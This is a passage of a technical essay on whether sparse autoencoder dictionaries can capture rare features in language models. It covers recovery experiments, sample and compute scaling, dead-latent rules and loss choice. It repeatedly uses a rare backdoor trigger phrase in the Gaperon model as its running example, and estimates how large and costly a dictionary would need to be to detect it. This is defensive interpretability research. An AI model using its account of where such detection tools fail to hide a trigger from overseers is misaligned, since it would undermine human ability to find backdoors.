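*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) uses data with 256 features that have random directions in 64 dimensions. In the simplest setting, each feature fires independently on one sample in 32, with a size between 1 and 2, so about eight are on at a time. In other settings, some features fire only alongside a "parent", which lowers their frequency to one in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 L1 dictionaries, with 20 random initializations in each of ten settings. Nine settings used 256 latents and one used 512. A fit counted as full recovery if every feature had its own latent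 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 dictionaries achieved this, although their reconstruction errors were at most about 0.1% of the data's squared size. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, and 215 of the 51,200 possible matches met the standard. The latents also fired 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase, because the dictionaries spread each sample over many poorly aligned latents.

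Rarity did not cause the failure. In the setting without parents, all the features were equally common, with about 8,000 training examples each, but the dictionaries still matched none of them. The dictionaries had as many latents as features, and the penalty was too weak to exclude features of this size. In the setting with the best-aligned latents, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 fits with a more common training method also produced no full recoveries, though a third of them had too few latents to succeed.

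Plascencia doesn't settle on a cause, but suggests that having eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions may contribute. That would fit *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which found that dictionaries fully recovered known features only when very few were active at once. The experiment can't isolate the effect of rarity, because the features that became rarer were also the ones tied to a parent.

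How many features a dictionary recovers also depends on its type. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 3,200 latents and about 20 features active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none but still explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

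The team then varied the frequencies from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. The TopK dictionary's recovery rate fell to 43 per cent, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. By the earlier argument, the best possible dictionary would also include the rare ones, since there was a latent for every feature. Training did not produce that dictionary, perhaps because the rarest features had too few examples.

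More examples would not be enough for a dictionary with too few latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples of data with 16,384 features, so even features that fired once in 2,000 samples had about 100,000 examples. No type of dictionary recovered its features perfectly, and the type with the best reconstruction recovered them poorly. They attribute part of the problem to the squared error, which is lower when a narrow dictionary mixes several features in one latent.

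By the cost formula, the rare features had little effect on the score in Korznikov and colleagues' test. All the features had the same range of sizes, so each one's share of the variance was roughly proportional to its frequency. If the TopK dictionary had found exactly the most common 43 per cent of features, the 57 per cent it missed would have accounted for only about 1.4 per cent of the variance. The dictionary left about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained, so nearly all of its error must have come from somewhere else.

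## How much data a rare feature needs

Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries may have missed rare features because the training data contained too few examples of them. A researcher can estimate the number of examples before training.

### Expected firings

As before, a feature with firing frequency $p$ fires about $pN$ times in a random sample of $N$ tokens. Each token has a chance of $1-p$ of not being a firing, so the chance that the sample contains none at all is

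$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table applies this to 4 billion tokens, the amount that Antoun and colleagues used for their main Gaperon dictionaries.

| Firing frequency | Expected firings | Chance of no firings | Tokens for 200 expected firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 400 | Almost zero | 2 billion |
| One in 100 million | 40 | Almost zero | 20 billion |
| One in a billion | 4 | 1.8% | 200 billion |
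| One in 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 2 trillion |
| One in 100 billion | 0.04 | 96% | 20 trillion |

These figures assume that firings are independent, but real text is repetitive. A feature for an obscure village might fire 20 times in an article about the village and nowhere else. If its frequency is one in a billion and the sample consists of whole articles, the expected number of firings is still 4, but the chance of seeing none rises from 1.8 to 82 per cent. Taking a few tokens from each of many documents reduces this problem.

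If learning a feature takes $m$ firings, the dictionary needs about

$$N = \frac{m}{p}$$

training tokens. A researcher who wants a 95 per cent chance of getting $m$ firings needs slightly more: $3/p$ tokens for one firing, or $117/p$ for a hundred. More tokens also use up computing power that could have gone into a larger dictionary. The other way to get more firings is to raise $p$ by choosing text in which the feature is more common.

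To get a rough minimum for $m$, suppose someone had marked every token on which the feature fires and averaged the activation vectors there. The feature contributes the same component of size $a$ each time. If the rest of each vector has length $R$ and points in a random direction, it shrinks to about $R/\sqrt{m}$ in the average. The cosine similarity between the average and the feature's true direction is then about

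$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + R^2/m}}$$

For the earlier example of a feature with 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, this gives 0.42 after 4 firings, 0.82 after 40 and 0.98 after 400. Reaching 0.95, Plascencia's threshold for a match, takes about 176 firings. If other latents already explain most of the vector and leave only 35 per cent of its squared length as noise, about 65 firings are enough. A dictionary is trained without labels showing which tokens belong together, so it probably needs more firings than this.

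### Seeing every rare feature

Someone looking for unknown mechanisms needs examples of all of them. If $K$ features each have frequency $p$, the expected number that never fire in the sample is $Ke^{-pN}$. To keep the chance of missing any feature below $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N = \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{p}$$

Suppose a network has a million features that each fire once in a billion tokens on average. About 18,000 of them would never fire in a sample of 4 billion tokens. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing every feature at least once, you would need about 17 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for one given feature.

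The same logarithm appears in proofs about dictionary learning. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of $n \log n$ samples determine the solution for $n$ equally rare features in $n$ dimensions. Błasiok and Nelson (2016), in *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm*, showed that a practical algorithm can succeed with that many. When each feature is on in about one sample in $n$, every algorithm needs at least a constant times $n \log n$ samples. These results assume noiseless data and no superposition.

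Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, allow more features than dimensions, and allow some features to be rarer than others. They study two older algorithms that alternate between estimating which features are on and updating the directions. To recover every direction to within a distance $\delta$, their guarantee needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\log K}{p_{\min}^3\, \delta^2}$$

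new samples in every round, where $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest feature. The proof assumes that

- the data has no noise, and the same number of features is on in every sample;
- the features' strengths have random signs and stay within fixed bounds;
- the true directions overlap only slightly;
- the starting dictionary is already close to the true one, or at least each of its entries clearly corresponds to a different feature.

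For a million features, the rarest with a frequency of one in ten million, and a distance of 0.1, the formula gives about $10^{24}$ samples per round, ignoring constants. Ruetz and Schnass call their bound a little too pessimistic and expect that $p_{\min}^{3/2}\,\delta$ could replace $p_{\min}^3\,\delta^2$, which would still give about 4 trillion samples. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, so a dictionary might succeed with less, but theory is far from guaranteeing that it will find features this rare.

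### Why rare latents learn slowly

Once the data contains enough examples, training still has to make use of them. The gradient of the squared error with respect to latent $i$'s decoder direction $d_i$ is

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(x-\hat{x})\big] = -2p\;\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(x-\hat{x})\,\big|\,z_i>0\big]$$

where $p$ is now the latent's own firing frequency. A token on which the latent is off contributes nothing, so the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $p$. With ordinary gradient descent, a latent that fires once in ten million tokens needs about 100,000 times as many updates as one that fires once in a hundred to correct the same fraction of its error. A higher learning rate would speed up the rare latent, but it could make training unstable for the common ones.

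Dictionary training commonly uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified case that Adam can at best reduce the ratio between learning speeds to its square root. In the example, the rare latent would still learn at least 300 times more slowly.

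Their proof holds Adam's running averages fixed, which is unrealistic for very rare features. A training recipe that Anthropic published in 2025 uses 32,768 tokens per update, so a feature that fires on one in 100 million tokens fires about once every 3,050 updates. With the recipe's settings, about 95 per cent of a firing's contribution to Adam's average of squared gradients has decayed by the next firing. Each firing therefore causes an update based almost entirely on one noisy example.

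Training also changes the common latents and the offset between appearances of the rare feature, so the rare latent has to fit a different reconstruction each time. If the latent sometimes fires by mistake, those tokens update it too. With ten false firings for every real one, ten of every eleven updates would come from unrelated tokens.

### A method that removes the frequency factor

Vafaii and colleagues propose BeFOND, a method that uses the natural gradient, which scales each update according to how much it would change the model's predictions. Changing a rare latent's direction affects few predictions, so BeFOND takes larger steps when updating it.

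In their theorem, $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, $D^*$ is the best such matrix for the current batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The latents are either on or off, and $E$ records how often each pair of them is on together, with each latent's own frequency on the diagonal. Ordinary gradient descent follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\eta\,(D-D^*)\,E$$

while the natural gradient follows

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\eta\,(D-D^*)$$

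Without $E$, the errors in rare and common directions shrink at the same rate. The theorem holds the batch and the latents' estimated activity fixed, and assumes that the expected frequencies under the model, including those of pairs, match the frequencies estimated from the batch.

However, if a feature never fires in a batch, $D^*$ contains no information about that feature's direction. The method could therefore reduce $m$, but $N$ would still be $m/p$.

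BeFOND also has no encoder. For each input, it repeatedly revises its estimate of which latents are on. When one latent accounts for part of the vector, the evidence for others with overlapping directions decreases.

Vafaii and colleagues tested it on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend the benchmark as a minimum test. Its features really are directions, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model.

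This experiment used one latent for every feature. The table gives the average F1 score for the rarest quarter of the features, where 1 means the matching latent fires exactly when the feature does. "Modified training" adds ways of keeping latents active, lowers the learning rate towards the end, and changes how many latents fire at once.

| Method | F1 on rare features | Dead latents | F1 with modified training | Dead latents with modified training |
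|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 | – | – |
| Matching Pursuit (picks latents one at a time) | 0.82 | 2 | – | – |
| Mean-field (iterative, trained with Adam) | 0.73 | 570 | – | – |
| L1 penalty | 0.52 | 149 | – | – |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 | 495 |
| BatchTopK (TopK across a whole batch) | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 | 367 |

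BeFOND did best, but the modifications more than doubled the Matryoshka score. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the team trained the baselines. Each modified result comes from a single run, while the others are averages over three runs. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same amount of data.

BeFOND with natural gradients throughout reached an F1 of 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates. Two versions that used ordinary gradients for the decoder were still below 0.28 after 100,000 updates. The team tuned each version separately, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

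*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports that a similar rescaling in TopK dictionaries, which keep their usual encoder, raised the average cosine similarity between latents and planted features from 0.17 to 0.48. This is a large improvement, but 0.48 is still a poor match.

Even the rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire 5,000 times as often as a feature with a frequency of one in ten million. Vafaii and colleagues also tested BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents and about 6 million training tokens, it matched a released dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens at detecting concepts from a single latent. But a one-in-ten-million feature would more likely than not be absent from those 6 million tokens.

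### How rules for dead latents can remove rare features

The methods used to keep latents active pose another risk to rare features. A latent's gradient is zero when its input to the ReLU is negative, so a "dead" latent, one that is off on every token, can't recover by itself. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes three common remedies. Resampling periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards poorly reconstructed vectors. An auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, and "ghost gradients" give them a training signal using a reconstruction made from the dead latents.

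All three methods need a rule for deciding which latents are dead. Usually, a latent counts as dead if it has not fired for some number of tokens $W$. A latent that perfectly tracks a feature of frequency $p$ has probability $e^{-pW}$ of not firing for that long. If $p$ is one in 100 million and $W$ is 10 million, the probability is about 90 per cent, as in the Gaperon example. Resampling would then erase a correct latent, and the other two methods would push it towards more common errors. Training on 4 billion tokens contains 400 such windows, so the latent would almost certainly be classed as dead at least once.

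To keep the risk of a wrong reset to about 5 per cent over that whole training run, $W$ would have to be about 500 million tokens, but latents that really are dead would then go unused for longer.

A rule for resetting inactive latents can work well on a benchmark and still remove latents for rarer features. In the modified Matryoshka training, Vafaii and colleagues reset latents that had been inactive for 100 updates, or about 100,000 samples. The rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire about 50 times in that many samples, so their latents are safe. A latent for a feature that fires once in ten million samples would be inactive throughout 99 per cent of such periods, so the rule would reset it.

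Anthropic's 2025 recipe applies a small penalty to every latent that isn't firing, which pushes it towards firing, so the recipe needs no cutoff. The team found this extremely helpful against dead latents. But between firings, the latent for a one-in-100-million feature is pushed for 10,000 times as long as the latent for a one-in-10,000 feature, which could make a correct but rare latent start firing on unrelated tokens.

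Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) propose a different remedy in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that latents die mainly because the L1 penalty works badly when directions overlap, not just because the data lacks variety. On synthetic data with heavily overlapping directions, TopK dictionaries also lost more than 95 per cent of their latents at typical settings. The proposed method reduced this to about 41 per cent. But it penalises a latent more heavily the lower its average activity, up to a cap. Unlike an ordinary L1 penalty, it could therefore exclude a strong feature just because the feature is rare.

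### Rarely firing latents that match no feature

The opposite mistake is to keep a rarely firing latent on the assumption that it represents a rare feature. When Bricken and colleagues trained very wide dictionaries in 2023, most of the latents fell into an "ultralow density" cluster of latents that fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the result and found that these latents had almost identical encoder directions, while their decoder directions looked random. The same encoder direction appeared when he trained with another random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices.

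In 2024 Anthropic suggested that these were latents the L1 penalty had killed before they could learn a useful decoder direction. On this account, whenever one fired, the penalty pushed it to fire less, which drove most of its encoder weights towards zero. The remaining weights were on neurons that are weakly active on all text, where they acted as a constant negative offset. The latents all ended up with the same encoder direction because it was an easy way to keep them off. The explanation comes from an informal research note, though the team reports checking some of its implications on larger models.

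To tell such a latent from one that represents a rare feature, a researcher can check whether the latent reduces reconstruction error when it fires and whether the examples it fires on have something in common.

### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can also train a second dictionary with a different random seed and check whether the same latent appears. This check should compare decoder directions, because the encoder directions of the ultralow-density latents recurred even though they matched no clear feature.

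In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared TopK dictionaries from different training runs. The dictionaries had 16,384 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens of activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. The researchers paired latents across runs and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. Multiplying the latents' firing frequencies by the number of training tokens gives the approximate number of firings in each group.

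| Firings per million tokens | Approximate firings in training | Latents | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 50–1,200 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 1,200–27,000 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 27,000–600,000 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 600,000–13 million | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,000 | 13–296 million | 33 | 0.96 |

The rarest latents agreed much less than the most common ones, although many of the rarest had hundreds of examples. If a latent needed 27,000 firings, a feature that appears once in ten million tokens would require 270 billion tokens, nearly seven times the 40 billion that Gao and colleagues used for their largest dictionary.

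That estimate may be too high, because runs can disagree for reasons other than a shortage of examples, such as having too few or too many latents. When Song and colleagues gave a dictionary 160 latents for 80 synthetic features, its latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but latents from different runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run ended up with a different set of good matches.

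In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on activations from GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 per cent. Even the lower rate is far too high for a lack of examples to be a likely cause of the instability.

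They found that the unstable latents from different runs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it differently. So a feature could lie in a region that every run represents and still have no latent of its own in most runs.

Peng and colleagues compared runs by dictionary size instead of frequency. In dictionaries of 512 latents, about 92 per cent had a match in another run, but only 55 per cent did in dictionaries of 32,768. Larger dictionaries tend to include rarer features, so the drop fits the same pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

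Agreement between runs can support a claim that a latent is real, but it is a risky way to decide which latents to keep. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often, and these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Someone looking for rare mechanisms could therefore discard the relevant latents without seeing a clear drop in explained variance. Keeping the latents from every run is safer. If each run had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a feature, at least one of five runs would find it 97 per cent of the time.

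## How large a dictionary a rare feature needs

A dictionary will miss a rare feature, even one with plenty of examples in the training data, if more common features take up all the latents. The most direct evidence on how many latents a dictionary needs to include a rare feature is a 2024 measurement by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet

The team compared three dictionaries, all trained on activations from the model's middle layer. The larger ones had many more dead latents, so the three dictionaries differed less in their number of live latents than their total sizes suggest.

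| Total latents | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

To decide whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, the team gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the prompt's last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person checked whether any explanation gave the concept, or part of it, as the latent's main subject. An explanation that said "especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, but one that mentioned Feynman as an example of a mid-20th-century physicist would not.

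By this test, the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although Claude could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them.

The team then tested how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that had few other common meanings. To estimate each concept's frequency, they searched text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on each side. This count is rough because it includes "lead" used as a verb, for example, and leaves out names followed by a comma.

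Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In all three, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. This threshold was similar for all four categories. The transition was gradual, so some concepts above the threshold had no latent and some below it did.

### A rule of thumb

If $A$ is the number of alive latents, the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of having its own latent is roughly

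$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{A}$$

The largest dictionary, with 12 million alive latents, has about a 50 per cent chance of having a latent for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. For the same chance, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents, or nearly 3 billion in total if 65 per cent were dead. The Gaperon trigger phrase, which appears about once in 100 million tokens, would need about 100 million alive latents.

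Templeton and colleagues themselves extrapolate to a billion latents, but this goes about 80 times beyond anything they trained. They also note that the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's. A rare concept might therefore lack a latent because it was rare in the dictionary's data, or because Claude had learned only a weak representation of it. A concept without its own latent may still be represented by several other latents together, as in their New York City example.

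The rule also ignores how strong a feature is. A latent for a feature of size $a$ is worth about $p\,a^2$ under the cost formula, so a feature twice the usual size should get a latent at a quarter of the usual frequency. A backdoor's trigger signal could be stronger or weaker than the features for fruits and cities, which would lower or raise the frequency at which it gets a latent.

The number of alive latents is also uncertain. A latent that correctly fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43 per cent chance of not firing during the team's 10-million-token test for dead latents, so the largest dictionary may have had more than 12 million working latents.

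A dictionary could also "have a latent" for a concept, and so pass the test, even if that latent detects the concept poorly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the study, objects to naming latents after the text they fire on most strongly. It points out that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent mostly fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

Anyone repeating the measurement with an automatic matching score should include an untrained dictionary for comparison. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) did this for image models, and the untrained dictionary's score rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. The best match improves by chance when there are more latents to choose from. Templeton and colleagues' test is less exposed to this problem because they considered five latents whatever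 the dictionary's size.

### Deriving the rule from feature frequencies

A simple model explains why the threshold falls in proportion to the number of latents. Suppose that the $i$th most common feature has frequency

$$p_i = c\, i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If all the features are equally strong and each needs one latent, the best dictionary covers the $A$ most common ones. The rarest feature it covers then has frequency

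$$p_A = c\, A^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, this is $c/A$, the same form as the rule. That case is Zipf's law, a common pattern in language in which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common. Templeton and colleagues offer Zipf's law only as a speculative explanation. The model does not predict $c$, which they measured as slightly below 1 for the concepts they tested.

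The number of latents needed depends heavily on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, finding features ten times rarer would take only 4.6 times as many latents, because there would be fewer features of intermediate frequency to cover first.

Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a collection of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by firing frequency and measured the slope of frequency against rank on log-log axes. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They interpret this as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. However, the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes imply an $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. Capturing features ten times rarer would then take 22 to 57 times as many latents. The slopes cover only ranks 100 to 10,000 and describe latents rather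 than features, so they are weak evidence about very rare features.

### Splitting and combining common features

The model assumes that a dictionary has at most one latent for each feature, but real dictionaries show feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, Claude's single San Francisco latent became eleven in the largest dictionary.

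Larger dictionaries also combine features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two firing at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement, although it adds no information. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, 200 latents would be enough, but a larger dictionary could use up to 10,000, one for each combination.

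Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to measure how much of a larger dictionary is new relative to a smaller one. They add a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

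Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the similarity of decoder directions served as a shortcut. For GPT-2, a latent in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. When the dictionary grew from 768 latents to 1,536, 657 of the latents in the larger dictionary were novel. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of about 0.35.

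*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, shows how well the shortcut works. Adding a single latent to the smaller dictionary reduced its error for 628 of the 657 novel latents and increased it for 598 of the other 879. Adding all the novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10 per cent.

The larger dictionary had 768 extra latents and 657 novel ones, so most of the extra capacity went to new information. But a dictionary with 768 latents lacks many common features, which are easy to find, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when a dictionary grows from 10 million latents to 100 million. Novel latents also aren't necessarily rare.

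Leask and colleagues found signs that latents in larger dictionaries can be combinations of simpler parts. They trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of one with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second dictionary explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

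One way to limit the waste is to combine dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and Leask collected the novel latents from several dictionaries into one with 40,214 latents and retrained its decoder. The combined dictionary reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary with 98,304 latents, but it used more latents per token, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Matryoshka training instead requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), this encourages the dictionary to keep broad, reusable latents, while later latents represent more specific concepts. However, the method doesn't reserve those later latents for rare features.

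### Continuous features

Continuous features can also take latents away from rare ones. In Michaud and colleagues' allocation model, where the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, one more latent for feature $i$ saves about

$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

In the best allocation, this saving is the same for every feature that has latents, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would reduce the loss. So $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and a feature gets no latent if its $n_i$ would be less than about one.

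If $\beta < \alpha$, common features go on absorbing most of the latents, as described earlier. If $\alpha < \beta$, extra latents for common features soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features covered grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. The frequency of the rarest covered feature falls as

$$N^{-(1+\alpha)} \ \text{ if } \alpha<\beta, \qquad N^{-(1+\beta)} \ \text{ if } \beta<\alpha$$

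The threshold on Claude fell roughly as $1/N$. This could be because feature frequencies follow Zipf's law and few latents are wasted, but it could also be because frequencies fall more steeply, $\beta$ is small, and most latents go to common features.

The case where $\beta < \alpha$ can be severe. Take a single continuous feature with $\beta = 0.05$, and let all other features be on or off, with $\alpha = 0.5$. In a dictionary of 100 million latents, the continuous feature keeps taking latents until one more would save only

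$$0.05 \times (10^8)^{-1.05} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

relative to its own frequency. An on-or-off feature is worth a latent only if it is at least that common, which means ranking in about the top 3 million. This matches the result of Michaud and colleagues' simulation.

They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, but manifolds whose strength varied did not keep absorbing latents. They also looked for signs of the problem in Gemma Scope. If many latents divided up one continuous feature, their directions should be almost identical to their neighbours'. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 such latents, out of many thousands. In the dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbours of these latents were all dead.

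Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a milder version of the problem. They trained five types of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct continuous concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. The dictionaries used considerably more latents than each concept had dimensions. Most represented years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit. The gains in reconstruction levelled off as more latents were included. Continuous features therefore seem to take more latents than they need, but there is no good evidence that they take most of a dictionary's latents.

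### How training compute grows

The computing power needed to train a dictionary is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training tokens. The number of latents grows roughly as $1/p$, and the number of tokens needed for $m$ firings is $m/p$. The compute therefore grows as

$$C \propto \frac{1}{p} \times \frac{m}{p} = \frac{m}{p^2}$$

A feature ten times rarer takes about 100 times as much.

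The table estimates this for one layer with 4,096-dimensional activations, assuming 200 firings and no dead latents. A dictionary has $2 \times 4{,}096$ parameters per latent, and training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

| Feature frequency | Latents | Tokens | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 10 million | 2 billion | 82 billion | $10^{21}$ |
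| One in 100 million | 100 million | 20 billion | 820 billion | $10^{23}$ |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | 200 billion | 8.2 trillion | $10^{25}$ |
| One in 10 billion | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 82 trillion | $10^{27}$ |

By the same estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Training a dictionary with an even chance of having a latent for the Gaperon trigger would therefore take about half as much computation as training the model, and the dictionary would cover only one layer. For a one-in-a-billion feature, training the dictionary would take about 50 times as much computation as training the model. Software that skips inactive latents can avoid much of the decoder's computation, but the encoder still has to compare every activation vector with every latent.

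The exponent of 2 is approximate. In the GPT-4 dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, the number of tokens grew only as the 0.65 power of the number of latents. If that trend continued, a feature ten times rarer would take about 45 times as much compute instead of 100, but they expect it to break. The Gemma Scope slopes suggest an $\alpha$ below zero, which would make the exponent larger than 2.

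### The largest published dictionaries

The largest dictionaries with published sizes appear to date from 2024. Templeton and colleagues' dictionary has the most latents, but Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 has more alive ones. Only 7 per cent of its 16 million latents are dead, which leaves about 15 million. By the rule of thumb, it should have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in 15 million tokens.

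The dictionaries that outside researchers can download are much smaller. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its widest dictionaries have about a million latents and are available at only four layers of each model. Google DeepMind (2025) said the collection was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. A single dictionary for one-in-a-billion features would have about eight times as many parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models, goes up to about 128,000 latents, which corresponds to a threshold of around one in 128,000 tokens.

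Whether such dictionaries need more text as well as more latents depends on how many firings a latent needs. Vafaii and colleagues report that the original Gemma Scope trained its 16,000-latent dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and its million-latent dictionaries on 16 billion. In the million-latent dictionaries, a one-in-a-million feature fires about 16,000 times during training. In Gao and colleagues' dictionary, which trained on 40 billion tokens, a feature at the threshold fires about 2,700 times. Both have too few latents. They have plenty of text if 200 firings are enough, but too little if a latent needs 27,000, the more cautious figure from comparing training runs.

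Storing a large model's activations on more text takes a lot of space. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes gathering activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. One layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At that rate, the 200 billion tokens in the table would take up about 2,200 terabytes.

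Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than it took to train the model. They suggested reducing the compute needed for each latent, for example by using only part of the dictionary on each token, or by using the network's gradients to learn rare features from fewer examples.

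## Choosing a loss: reconstruction error or effect on the output

A larger dictionary is one way to get a latent for a rare feature. Another is to change the training loss so that the feature counts for more each time it fires.

### Why squared error misjudges importance

Squared error scores a feature by its size in the activation vector. The feature's effect on the output also depends on the later layers, which amplify some directions and barely respond to others.

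Suppose features A and B each have size 1, fire equally often and point in perpendicular directions. The model gives "yes" and "no" a 50 per cent chance each of being the next word. Through the later layers, one unit of A raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.01 and one unit of B raises them by 1, so the gradient is a hundred times larger along B. Omitting either feature adds 1 to the squared error, but omitting A lowers the probability of "yes" only to 49.75 per cent, while omitting B lowers it to 27 per cent.

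The usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

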